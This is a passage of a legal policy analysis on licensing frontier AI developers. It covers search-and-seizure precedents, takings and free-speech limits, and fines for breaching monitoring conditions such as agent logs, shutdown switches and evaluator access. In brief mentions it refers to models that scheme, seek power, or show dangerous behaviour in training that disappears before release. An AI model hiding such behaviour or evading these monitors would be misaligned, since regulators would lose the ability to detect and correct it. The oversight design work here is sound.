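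### Five disputes over compulsory tracking and reporting

The main American cases are *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. Department of Transportation* (2016), *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), *Mexican Gulf Fishing v. Department of Commerce* (2023), *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025) and *Wheely v. City of New York* (2026). Airbnb's duty came from a city law on booking websites, while the other four concerned trades that need a licence or permit.

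| Case and result | Who had to supply data | What data | How often | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Owner-Operator*: upheld | Lorry drivers and hauliers | Driving time, mileage, engine hours, approximate location | Recorded at least hourly on the road, shown to officials on request | Closely regulated trade, with a reasonable inspection scheme |
| *Airbnb*: blocked | Booking websites | Hosts' names, addresses, contact details, rentals and fees | Monthly | Demand covered almost every host, with no prior review |
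| *Mexican Gulf*: struck down | Charter fishing boats | Location | At least hourly | No authority in the statute |
| *Thompson*: upheld | Lobster boats with federal permits | Time and location | Every minute when moving, every six hours in dock | Automatic, narrow tracking in a trade that both sides treated as closely regulated |
| *Wheely*: upheld, under appeal | Companies that dispatch pre-booked cars | Time and place of each pick-up and drop-off, driver, vehicle | Monthly | Closely regulated trade |

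### Lorries and charter boats

Federal law has limited lorry drivers' hours since the 1930s, and for decades drivers recorded them on paper. In 2015 the Transportation Department ordered most drivers to use a device that connects to the engine and records their hours automatically. A drivers' association argued that the device was an unlawful search, like the tracker in *Jones*. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, did not decide whether the device was a search, because it found that the rule would be reasonable even if it was.

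Several limits made that decision easier. The device records location only to within about a mile, or about ten miles when the driver marks a trip as personal. Drivers and hauliers hold the data until an official asks for it. Congress had ordered the devices and let the department use the data only to enforce safety rules for commercial vehicles. The same court had thrown out an earlier version of the rule in 2011 because the department had not dealt with the risk that employers would use the devices to harass drivers.

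The National Marine Fisheries Service, which manages fishing in federal waters, ordered about 1,300 charter fishing boats in the Gulf of Mexico to carry trackers that reported their position even when the owners were using the boats privately. The Fifth Circuit held that the fisheries statute didn't authorise the order. It also found that the agency had neither answered the owners' privacy objections nor shown that the benefits justified the cost. The judges added that the rule very likely violated the Fourth Amendment too, but they didn't base their decision on this.

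### The Maine lobster boats

Maine requires a tracker on every boat with a federal lobster permit, under a plan that a commission of Atlantic states adopted in 2022. The plan is meant mainly to keep rare whales from getting tangled in fishing lines, and also to improve data on lobster stocks. Frank Thompson, a lobsterman, objected that the state would track him on family outings. According to his petition to the Supreme Court, he once used the boat to take his daughter-in-law to the mainland to give birth.

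Thompson suggested milder methods, such as tracking boats only in federal waters or recording their position less often. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, replied that the *Burger* test requires officials to show that they need to search without a warrant, but not that they have chosen the least intrusive method. The judges also accepted that the data might become unreliable if crews could turn the trackers off.

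The judges admitted that a constant search tests the limits on time that *Burger* requires, but tracking every boat in the same way prevents officials from singling out one owner. The judges thought the scope was narrow because the tracker reports only time and position, not everything done on board. This last reason makes the case harder to rely on for AI, because a log of an agent's actions is the equivalent of a record of everything done on board.

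Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* exaggerates the reach of the appeals ruling on Maine's GPS tracking when it warns that any agency could now copy the state's method and impose endless tracking with no judge involved. Thompson's side had conceded in the trial court that lobstering was closely regulated, and the appeals judges refused to let him withdraw the concession. Maine Department of Marine Resources' *Brief in Opposition* (2026) pointed out that the ruling rested on this concession and on Maine's admission that the tracking was a search.

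The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 5 October 2026, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026). Maine can keep tracking about 1,200 permit holders, and the First Circuit's ruling still binds the federal trial courts beneath it. But the refusal does not mean the justices agreed with the ruling, because they turn down nearly all petitions and rarely explain why.

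The Supreme Court has not decided whether the property rule in *Jones* limits trackers that a regulator orders a business to install. Thompson's lawyers argued that appeals courts disagree about this. The Sixth Circuit, for example, has applied *Jones* to parking officers who chalk tyres, while the First Circuit thought the *Jones* line of cases a poor comparison because those cases concerned criminal investigations. The justices have also not decided whether an agency may impose constant tracking on an industry that isn't closely regulated, a question that a frontier developer would probably raise.

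### Monthly copies of customer records

New York City restricts short-term lets of whole flats. In 2018 it passed a law to catch offenders, which would have required booking websites to send it details of almost every host each month. A federal judge blocked the law in January 2019, before it took effect. He held that Airbnb had its own privacy interest in its customer records, which it kept confidential for commercial reasons. The city was demanding records on law-abiding hosts as well as suspects, indefinitely, without giving the company a chance to contest individual demands. He thought nobody would have considered ordering a whole industry to copy out its customer files every month when records were kept on paper. The city settled in 2020 for quarterly reports on a narrower set of listings.

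Judge Colleen McMahon of the same court upheld a similar duty in April 2026. Wheely, a chauffeur service, had challenged rules that require dispatch companies to report every trip to the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission. According to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026), she rejected its claims under the Fourth Amendment, the First Amendment and the Stored Communications Act, which limits when online companies can disclose customers' data. According to Wheely's *Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2026), she found the hire-car trade closely regulated and the reporting duty reasonable, and added that the companies could in any case challenge the duty in a state court.

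This additional reason is the weakest part of the decision. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) objects that prior review exists so that a business can contest the scope of a particular demand. A rule that demands everything indefinitely gives a judge no particular demand to examine. The Chamber is a business lobby, but its argument is sound and would apply equally to a permanent feed of AI logs.

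The data is also only loosely related to the city's purpose. The commission began collecting drop-off details in 2017 to identify tired drivers. Trip times help show how long a driver has worked, but a passenger's exact address doesn't. The commission replied that locations would help it check the records and investigate complaints. That is a fair reason to obtain the address for a disputed trip, but a poor one for collecting every address, sometimes to within about three feet. The commission had conceded that almost none of its drivers worked excessive hours.

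According to Wheely's brief, the commission has released at least some trip data in response to nearly 8,000 public-records requests since 2015, and it has given data to other government bodies 42 times, 13 of them without a subpoena or warrant. The reports don't contain passengers' names, but according to the brief, internet users have identified passengers by comparing released trip data with public information. A city official testified that she had not released precise locations in response to public requests since joining the commission in November 2021.

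The Second Circuit appeals court temporarily froze the rules in April. In May it declined to block them for the rest of the appeal but agreed to hear the case quickly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August. That month the same court struck down a city law that made food delivery companies give customers' data to restaurants, according to Reuters' *US appeals court declares NYC law on sharing food delivery customers’ data* (2026). The court ruled on free-speech grounds, whereas Wheely's appeal relies on search and seizure law, so the decision helps the company only indirectly.

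### Data retention in the EU

A 2006 EU directive required phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. They didn't have to keep the content of calls or messages. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the EU struck the directive down because it covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to crime, and set no adequate limits on officials' access.

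The court held that storing the data interferes with privacy even if no official ever reads it. American judges have worried much more about access, so a rule requiring developers to keep their own logs would be harder to justify in Europe than in the US.

Sweden and the UK had retention laws of their own. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the EU court ruled that member states could not order general and indiscriminate retention even to fight serious crime. Governments complained that investigators can't know in advance whose records they will need. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court allowed several exceptions:

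- temporary retention of everyone's traffic and location data during a serious threat to national security that is real and either present or foreseeable, with independent review;
- retention that targets particular groups or places, to fight serious crime or prevent serious threats to public security;
- retention of everyone's IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, for a limited period and for the same purposes;
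- retention of users' basic identity details;
- orders to preserve quickly, for a limited time, data that a company already holds.

A short storage period doesn't make a general duty to retain data lawful. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the court rejected a German law that would have kept most traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four. But it has been more flexible outside telecoms. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), it let governments keep records for six months on all the air passengers the scheme lawfully covered, but for the full five years only if evidence linked a passenger to terrorism or serious crime. In 2024 it allowed IP addresses to be retained to pursue online copyright infringement, provided companies stored them separately from data that could reveal people's private lives.

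None of these exceptions permits storing everyone's conversations. In *Schrems* (2015), the court said that giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to privacy, and no public interest can justify doing that. Most of these cases concerned telecoms companies, and the telecoms privacy directive they applied may not cover a chatbot. But the court relied on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which would also apply to an EU law on AI logs.

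### Getting the data from cloud companies

Lu examines whether a US regulator could lawfully get information about AI models from the cloud companies whose machines run them. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so she first asks when a cloud company is acting for the state. Courts have let companies such as Google and Facebook scan customers' files for images of child abuse, partly because the companies had their own reasons to do so. Federal law requires them to report what they find but doesn't require them to search. There is no public sign that the big cloud companies examine the models their customers train. If a statute required them to start, a court might treat them as government agents and their checks as government searches.

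Lu then asks what customers can expect to keep private. In 1979 the US Supreme Court held that a suspect had no protected privacy in the phone numbers he had dialled, because the phone company used them for its own business. Lu treats the amount of computing a customer buys the same way. She thinks encrypted data is different, because the customer has in effect locked it in a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued against this view in 2001, comparing encryption to writing in a foreign language. The usual reply is that a good encryption key can't be guessed, even though anyone can learn a language. Courts haven't settled the question for cloud data, though *Carpenter* makes Lu's side of the argument stronger than it was in 2001.

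Accepting a cloud contract probably doesn't count as consent either. Courts disagree about how far terms of service can reduce a customer's rights, and the terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google leave customers in control of their data.

Lu also points out that appeals courts disagree about whether officials may open a file without a warrant when a program has flagged it but no employee has opened it. The same question applies to conversations flagged by a developer's safety filter, which could flag thousands a day. This is another reason to require a warrant before officials read them.

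Lu's argument is much weaker against a duty on agent operators. A hospital that reports what its own scheduling agent did is not breaking into a customer's encrypted files, although the log may still contain patients' details.

### Which AI duties would survive

Statutory authority is the easiest to get right of the features that decided these cases, and its absence was enough to defeat the charter-boat rule. Third parties' data causes the most trouble, because the people it describes hold no licence and usually have no say. A monitoring duty looks like general surveillance when the data is only loosely linked to its purpose, and weak limits on later use make that suspicion harder to answer. Off-duty tracking has mattered less than one might expect, since Thompson lost, but the trucking rule's less precise location data for personal trips was an easy safeguard to include.

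The table scores three automatic data feeds that a licensing law could require for the regulator, from 0 (a serious legal weakness) to 2 (little difficulty), assuming the statute expressly names the data. Server status data, sent by the developer, would show which models were running, on how many chips, and whether the shutdown system worked. Agent action logs, sent by the operator, would show each tool call, permission and result. Full user conversations, sent by the developer, would include every prompt and answer.

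| Feature | Server status data | Agent action logs | Full user conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-duty coverage | 2: no private activity | 1: staff may use agents privately | 0: includes private life |
| Third parties' data | 2: almost none | 1: patients, customers, suppliers | 0: almost nothing else |
| Statutory authority | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Link between data and purpose | 2: shows whether a model can be stopped | 1: strong for risky actions, weak for routine ones | 0: most have nothing to do with safety |
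| Limits on later use | 2: little to misuse except trade secrets | 1: workable with strict rules | 0: useful to police, litigants and thieves |

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because one serious weakness can sink a duty.

A requirement to report server status data should survive a legal challenge even if AI isn't a closely regulated industry. Courts have long accepted requirements to report a few defined facts regularly. In 1974, for instance, the US Supreme Court upheld a rule that banks must report large cash transactions. Server status data also resembles the computing measures that Lu thinks cloud companies could lawfully report.

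A feed of agent action logs would be much riskier. *Thompson* and *Owner-Operator* both relied on the closely regulated exception, which probably doesn't cover frontier AI yet. Without it, a court could follow *Airbnb* and block the feed. The trucking rule is a better model. Operators would keep the logs, and the regulator would request those for a particular agent and period. A hospital's log could record that the agent moved patient 4417's appointment to Tuesday, while the hospital kept the list matching numbers to names. An automatic feed might still be defensible for a few dangerous kinds of action, such as an agent trying to change its own permissions.

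Courts in both the US and the EU would probably reject a requirement to give a regulator a feed of full conversations, so the regulator would have to rely on targeted preservation orders and warrants.

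## Limits from free speech, property and trade secrets

A monitoring condition that satisfies the law on searches could still be unconstitutional because it takes a developer's property or forces the company to speak. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation, and the First Amendment protects freedom of speech. A licence might require a developer to give up some of either right.

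### The price of a building permit

The government can often refuse a permit altogether, but it can't always require an applicant to give up a constitutional right to get one. If it can't justify the requirement, the requirement is an unconstitutional condition. The most precise test for such conditions comes from land disputes.

In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the commission would allow a couple to build a larger house by the beach only if they let the public walk along their stretch of sand. It argued that the house would block the view of the sea from the road. The US Supreme Court found no "essential nexus", or real link, between the demand and this harm, because a path for people already on the beach would not improve the view from the road.

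*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a limit on how much a government can demand in return for a permit. Florence Dolan wanted to enlarge her plumbing supply shop in Oregon, and the city demanded part of her land for flood control and a cycle path. The Supreme Court accepted that both demands had some link to the extra runoff and traffic expected from a bigger shop, but held that the city hadn't shown they were roughly proportional to those effects.

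Coy Koontz wanted to build on 3.7 acres of his land in Florida, much of it wetland, and offered to leave another 11 acres undeveloped. Officials told him to build on one acre instead, or to pay for work on public wetlands several miles away, and refused the permit when he declined. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that the same test applies when officials refuse a permit and when they ask for money, even if they were entitled to refuse the permit outright. The justices worried that an owner will accept almost any demand if the permit is worth more than the property at stake. A frontier developer would be under the same pressure to accept conditions on its licence.

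In *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024), a dispute over a $23,420 traffic fee for a small prefabricated home, the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled that legislatures must follow the test too. In the opinion's example, a planning commission grants a permit only if the owner hosts its annual holiday party in her back garden. A deployment licence that required free use of the model for government departments would closely resemble that condition.

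The three monitoring conditions are much more closely linked to the harm, because each helps someone notice or stop a dangerous model. Whether they are proportionate depends on details such as what a log must contain and how long the company must keep it. *Sheetz* left open whether a condition imposed on a whole class must fit each member as closely as one imposed on an individual. A licence could reduce this legal risk by letting a developer show that its model needs lighter monitoring.

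### How far the test reaches beyond land

The U.S. Supreme Court has applied the general doctrine to conditions on speech, religion, travel and access to federal courts. But it developed the two-part test of link and proportion for land-use permits, and it has used other tests elsewhere.

*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) slightly extended the reach of the land-use test. California had let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Supreme Court ruled that this took the growers' property, because it took away their right to keep people out. But the Court said that a licence conditioned on access for reasonable health and safety inspections should satisfy both parts of the test.

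This helps an AI regulator that wants to send evaluators into a developer's offices, but it is less certain to protect a resident examiner, who would be there permanently. The regulator should be able to explain why periodic visits wouldn't be enough, for example because dangerous behaviour can appear during training and disappear before release.

A developer can claim that a licence imposes an unconstitutional condition only if the government couldn't have ordered the same thing directly. Congress can require factories to install emergency stops without compensating the owners. It could probably also require developers to keep logs and build shutdown switches without compensation, so those duties raise few property problems with or without a licence. Requiring developers to disclose what is in the logs is harder to justify.

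### Pesticides, raisins and cigarettes

A trade secret is valuable information that a business keeps from its competitors, such as a recipe or a method of training a model. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause can protect such secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides, and objected to the agency's plans to disclose some of the data and use it to assess rivals' products.

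The result depended on what the government had promised by law when Monsanto submitted the data. From October 1978, companies knew from the statute that the agency could disclose much of their data. Monsanto still submitted data to get its registrations, so disclosure under the statute was not a taking. Between 1972 and 1978, however, the government had promised by law to protect anything properly marked as a trade secret. Breaking that promise would be a taking if the company didn't receive adequate compensation. Even then, Monsanto could sue for money but couldn't stop the disclosure.

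An AI licensing law should state from the start who may see a developer's secrets and which of them may be published. If Congress promised confidentiality and later withdrew that promise, the government might have to compensate developers for secrets it had already collected.

Raisin growers had more success than Monsanto in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal price-support scheme required the Horne family to give the government 47 per cent of its crop in one year as a condition of selling the rest, and the Supreme Court held that this was a taking. According to the syllabus published by FindLaw, selling produce is not a benefit that the government may withhold until growers waive their rights. *Takings Clause*, a summary of the case, explains that the justices limited *Monsanto* by contrasting raisins with dangerous pesticides.

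Cigarettes fall between the two. Massachusetts ordered tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand and reserved the power to publish the lists. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit blocked the law. The lead opinion found that publication would help competitors copy brands worth billions of dollars. Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly* (2002) adds that the state had offered no substantial benefit in return, so it couldn't make disclosure a condition of selling a legal product. The case is a weak precedent because the three judges split three ways, as Holland & Knight (2004) noted.

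The lead opinion also suggested a milder rule like Minnesota's, which made companies report only whether their products contained certain harmful substances, such as arsenic and lead. An AI regulator could likewise publish that a model can break into company networks without revealing how the developer trained it.

### Is deploying a model a special benefit?

The government can require a lot from developers in return for permission to deploy if deployment is a special benefit, like registering a pesticide. But if deployment is an ordinary freedom, like selling raisins, the government can regulate it but can't make developers give up their trade secrets in exchange for permission.

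Developers have released models for years without permission, which makes deployment look like an ordinary freedom. Congress shouldn't be able to turn it into a benefit just by banning it and offering exemptions, since it could do the same to any trade. But a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack is more like a pesticide than a raisin. The comparison with pesticides is more convincing if the licence covers only models with dangerous capabilities. Even then, danger might not settle the question, because the tobacco companies won even though cigarettes are dangerous.

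Confidentiality makes this dispute much less important. A secret loses its legal protection when its owner gives it to people who have no duty to keep it. If an evaluator must keep the secret and faces penalties for leaking it, the developer keeps its advantage over competitors. According to a Lawfare article, the Takings Clause could be a significant barrier to many AI proposals. That seems right for rules that force developers to publish their secrets, but too pessimistic for rules that only require confidential access.

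### xAI's challenge to California

The first big test of these arguments against an AI law was a challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering twelve topics. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the company argued that AB 2013 took its trade secrets, compelled it to speak and was too vague.

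Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. That early ruling didn't finally decide whether the law is valid, so AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* goes too far in calling it the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), Bernal accepted that details of datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found xAI's claims too general and abstract. A developer that identified a particular secret and showed the harm disclosure would cause might do better.

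xAI would also have to explain why its competitors could comply. Mondaq's *When courts become the regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had published their summaries without going to court. The same article identifies a better argument for xAI, that the law also covers models released before it existed. Monsanto knew the rules when it submitted its later data, but a developer could not have designed an old model around a disclosure duty that came later. A licensing law could avoid this problem by applying its publication rules only to new models.

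Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thought the case worth following, although the law was modest, because the complaint previewed constitutional arguments against AI regulation. xAI has since made more such arguments in a suit against Colorado over that state's AI Act, filed on 9 April according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

### Are models speech?

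Whether an AI licence would be constitutional depends partly on whether a model is speech. Governments routinely license lorry drivers, but requiring a licence to publish a newspaper would be unconstitutional.

Courts have protected some computer code as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, challenged rules that required a licence to export his encryption program, Snuffle. A district court held that Snuffle's source code, the version programmers read, was speech. A Ninth Circuit panel agreed in 1999, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never ruled on it. Other appeals courts have since protected source code as a way of exchanging ideas, while letting the government regulate what the code does.

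Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, applied these cases to model licensing. The project's supervisor works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and the project's web page describes the paper as a starting point. In a version of the paper titled *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which are billions of numbers that people don't use to explain ideas to each other.

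They favour more protection for a model's output. A person who uses a model to write a leaflet is still speaking, as they would be with a typewriter, though the model has no speech rights of its own. Readers may also have a right to receive the output. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad, because it burdened their right to receive it. Judges haven't settled how this applies to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not prepared at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

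Critics could reply that a language model's function is to produce language, so weights and output can't be separated as neatly as Mark and Scher suggest. This objection is serious because a ban on printing presses would restrict speech even though a press expresses nothing. Congress should draft a licensing law on the assumption that some First Amendment protection applies, as Mark and Scher recommend.

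### When a licence becomes a prior restraint

A prior restraint stops speech before anyone hears it, and courts distrust it more than punishment afterwards. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's censors, and the state convicted him even though it admitted that it would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the scheme lacked three safeguards:

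- within a short, fixed time, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court;
- any restraint before a court rules must be brief and only preserve the existing position;
- the court must decide promptly, and the censor must prove that the law doesn't protect the film.

The justices later relaxed the rule on who must go to court for some business licences, but still required a deadline for decisions. In *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990), they rejected a licensing scheme for sex shops and similar businesses partly because city inspectors could delay an application indefinitely. An AI licence that depended on an evaluator's test would have the same fault if the evaluator had no deadline. The 21-day test in S. 5061 avoids that problem.

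Permit schemes need fewer safeguards when they don't depend on what people say. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court let a city require permits for large events in its parks without all the safeguards *Freedman* requires, as long as officials applied clear standards and courts could review their decisions. Courts review such content-neutral laws less strictly, asking whether they serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A law aimed at particular content usually faces strict scrutiny, so the government must show that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

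Mark and Scher think most safety tests would count as content-neutral, because they look for dangerous conduct such as scheming or seeking power. They admit that the line between conduct and content is blurred, because a model acts mainly by producing text. A rule that a model must refuse to explain how to make a bioweapon, for example, is about content. They expect a narrow rule of that kind to survive even strict scrutiny, since the Supreme Court in 2010 upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful negotiation. They also acknowledge that training a model to pass one test can change its answers on unrelated subjects, a problem that narrow drafting can't fully solve.

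*Freedom First*, by the libertarian group the Advocates, rejects licensing as a prior restraint that presumes innovation guilty. It would rely instead on existing laws against fraud, discrimination and defamation. Those laws would come too late to prevent irreversible harm, but the group's suspicion of official discretion is well founded. If a regulator could refuse a licence because a model was "unsafe", without defining the word, it could use that power to punish a company for its chatbot's political output.

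Monitoring conditions are easier to defend than a veto over release because logging and evaluator access, unlike a shutdown order, don't stop anyone from speaking. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok, which had some 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the law affected speech but accepted the government's worry about China collecting users' data, which was unrelated to the content of the videos. An order to stop a model from breaking into computers could be defended on similar grounds.

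The length of the order would still matter. Anthropic's draft bill comes closest to meeting the *Freedman* standard because it would make the government go to court first. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders are more vulnerable, since they could block a model for about six weeks before ordinary court review. The AI Kill Switch Act is the most vulnerable of the three because it sets no expiry date.

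### When a report becomes compelled speech

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people say things. The main test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which concerned a lawyer's advertisement. A state may require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about its own services if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. Courts apply stricter tests to other disclosures, as the Second Circuit did in *DoorDash, Inc. v. City of New York* (August 2026).

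| Case | What the law required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* (1985) | A lawyer offering "no win, no fee" had to say that losing clients might still owe costs | Upheld, as facts about his own service |
| *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) | Licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, had to advertise state-funded abortions | Probably unlawful, because the notice concerned the state's services and a controversial subject |
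| *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) | Social media companies had to report how they defined and handled hate speech and extremism | Probably unlawful, because it demanded their views on contested subjects |
| *DoorDash* (2026) | Delivery platforms had to give restaurants their customers' names, contact details and orders | Unlawful, because the data concerned third parties and the law went further than the city could justify |

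In *NIFLA*, California argued that speech by licensed professionals deserves less protection. The Supreme Court objected that states could then reduce anyone's speech rights simply by requiring a licence. A frontier developer would therefore keep its ordinary speech rights after accepting a licence.

Reports of server status contain plain facts about the developer's own service. They still don't fit *Zauderer* perfectly, because the Second Circuit stressed that its purpose is to inform customers, and only the regulator sees a confidential report. A reporting requirement should still survive a free speech challenge, since businesses routinely file factual reports with governments. Even under a stricter test, a short list of facts would be a modest burden for an important purpose.

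Collecting users' conversations is much harder to justify. The New York law presumed that every diner consented to sharing their data and made them opt out again with each order. The city couldn't show why asking for consent first would work less well. A regulator that wanted a feed of conversations would likewise have to show why targeted requests wouldn't be enough. The regulator's safety purpose would help its case, however. In a separate opinion, Judge Michael Park criticised New York for merely favouring restaurants over platforms, and contrasted this with disclosures that protect health and safety.

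A developer could object more strongly if it had to state an opinion, such as that its model posed a catastrophic risk. Lu raises this objection to making cloud companies report subjective judgements rather than measurements of computing. A rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have made cloud companies flag models with potentially malicious capabilities, but it included no criteria for identifying them.

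Outside evaluators can avoid this problem by giving the opinion themselves. The FRONTIER Act partly loses that advantage by making the developer publish the verifier's report, which might force a company to publish criticism it rejects. The regulator could prevent this by publishing the redacted report itself.

Requiring a shutdown capability raises the question of whether forcing engineers to write code forces them to speak. Apple argued that it does in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so no court settled the point. Lu's similar objection to compulsory decryption tools rests partly on the privacy that cloud companies promise their customers. A shutdown switch would not break that promise, and its code matters for what it does rather than for any idea it conveys. The law should still specify only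 the result, such as halting a model within a minute, and let the developer decide how to write the code.

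## Fines, suspension and revocation

A monitoring condition that courts uphold still needs a penalty for breaching it. A developer might let its logging lapse or keep an examiner waiting for weeks. If the regulator could respond only by revoking the licence, it would probably do nothing.

### The enforcement ladder

Most licensing regulators have a range of sanctions and move from lighter to heavier ones. Suppose a developer can't produce the logs for one of its models.

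| Step | What the regulator could do |
|---|---|
| Warning | Name the missing records and give the developer a week to find them |
| Corrective order | Order it to repair its logging by a set date and prove that the repair works |
| Fine | Charge it for each day the fault continues after that date |
| Restriction | Bar it from taking new customers, or from letting the model use outside tools |
| Suspension | Take the model off the market until the logging works |
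| Revocation | End the licence, so that the developer has to apply again |

The ladder is based on responsive regulation, a theory that the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out in a 1992 book of that name. They argued that some companies obey rules out of duty or concern for their reputation, while others obey only when disobeying would be worse for them. Punishing every lapse makes cooperative companies resentful, and they stop volunteering information, but relying only on persuasion lets other companies cheat. They concluded that a regulator should start with persuasion, escalate if the company doesn't respond, and ease off once it complies. They drew the sanctions as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom, but they thought persuasion worked best when everyone knew that the regulator had a severe sanction in reserve.

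The theory fits frontier AI fairly well, because a regulator supervising only a handful of developers would deal with each of them often enough to build a record of who cooperates. It fits less well when a single failure could be catastrophic. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in 2008 that a regulator facing such a risk may have to go straight to the top of the ladder. The ladder is therefore better suited to faults in logging and access, while emergency orders, which have their own timetable, are for models that are dangerous now.

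The FRONTIER Act, in the bill text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, doesn't expressly require a developer to make the fixes its verifier recommends. The developer must respond to the recommendations, and the Under Secretary can order a further assessment to check. Lying about the fixes would risk a fine of up to $1 million a day, but a developer that openly refused to make them might face no fine unless it had also broken its own safety framework. The government could then do little until the danger became imminent enough for an emergency order. A power to issue corrective orders would let it require the fixes sooner.

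### A gambling company that nearly lost its licence

The licences of British gambling companies require them to check for signs of money laundering and of customers being harmed by gambling. In March 2023 the Gambling Commission announced that three William Hill businesses would pay £19.2 million for failing to do so, then the largest payment in any of its enforcement cases. One new customer had spent £23,000 in 20 minutes without any checks.

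The Commission said it had seriously considered suspending the licence. It accepted the payment instead because the company admitted its failings at once and quickly began to fix them, as Ayres and Braithwaite would expect under a credible threat. However, William Hill had already paid £6.2 million in 2018 over similar failings, so the earlier penalty was evidently too small to prevent a repeat.

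### How large a fine has to be

A company that cares only about money will comply when

*chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach*

Several American bills propose a fine of $1 million a day. If a developer breaks a condition for 30 days and has a 20 per cent chance of being caught, its expected fine is 0.2 × 30 × $1 million, or $6 million.

The strength of the $6 million fine depends on how much extra money a developer makes by breaking the condition. Comparing the fine with total revenue makes it look weaker than it is, because a developer would earn most of that revenue whether or not it complied. Anthropic's revenue, for example, was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is $222 million a day, so the company would take in $6 million in about 40 minutes.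 The following table estimates the extra money a company of Anthropic's size would make by breaking the condition.

| Breach | Gain per day | Daily fine needed at a 20% chance of detection | Chance of detection needed at $1 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not paying for an AI model to read the logs of a million agent runs | $10,000 | $50,000 | 1% |
| Skipping a safeguard that would have reduced revenue by 1% | $2.2 million | $11 million | Impossible |
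| Selling a banned model that brings in a quarter of revenue | $55 million | $277 million | Impossible |

A fine of $1 million a day is therefore ample for a developer that skimps on reading its logs. It is far too small where a condition costs the developer sales, since even certain detection wouldn't make compliance pay. (Revenue overstates the gain somewhat, because running a model is expensive.)

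Nobody could sell a banned model to the public in secret, so detection would be nearly certain. Yet the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for defying an emergency order is $10 million a day, less than a fifth of what the model in the table brings in daily. To enforce these orders, the bill relies on prison sentences and on injunctions, which a judge would have to grant once the government had shown a violation. A large developer that ran a frontier model without registering would be fined $10,000 a day, which Anthropic earns in about four seconds. This is the bill's weakest fine, although the breach is the one that most resembles operating without a licence.

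Better detection reduces the fine a regulator needs to deter violations. If the chance of catching the developer that skipped the safeguard rose from 20 to 80 per cent, the fine needed would fall from $11 million to less than $3 million a day. Logs that an outsider can check for tampering would help to raise that chance, as would random demands to produce them. Failing to produce a log should carry the same penalty as the breach it might have revealed, because otherwise a developer that had committed a breach would have a reason to destroy the log.

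The probability in the formula must also include the chance that the government wins in court. If it wins three cases in four, the expected fine falls from $6 million to $4.5 million. Damage to a developer's reputation raises the expected penalty, and may deter the developer more than the fine does.

A fixed fine deters a company less as its revenue grows, whereas a fine set as a percentage of revenue grows with it. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*), an average of $183 million a day, which is about a fifth below the rate at the end of October. The EU's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models, 3 per cent of annual turnover, would be about $2.4 billion for a company with annual revenue of $81 billion. A 20 per cent chance of that fine is an expected loss of $486 million, compared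 with the $67 million the company would bring in by skipping the safeguard for 30 days.

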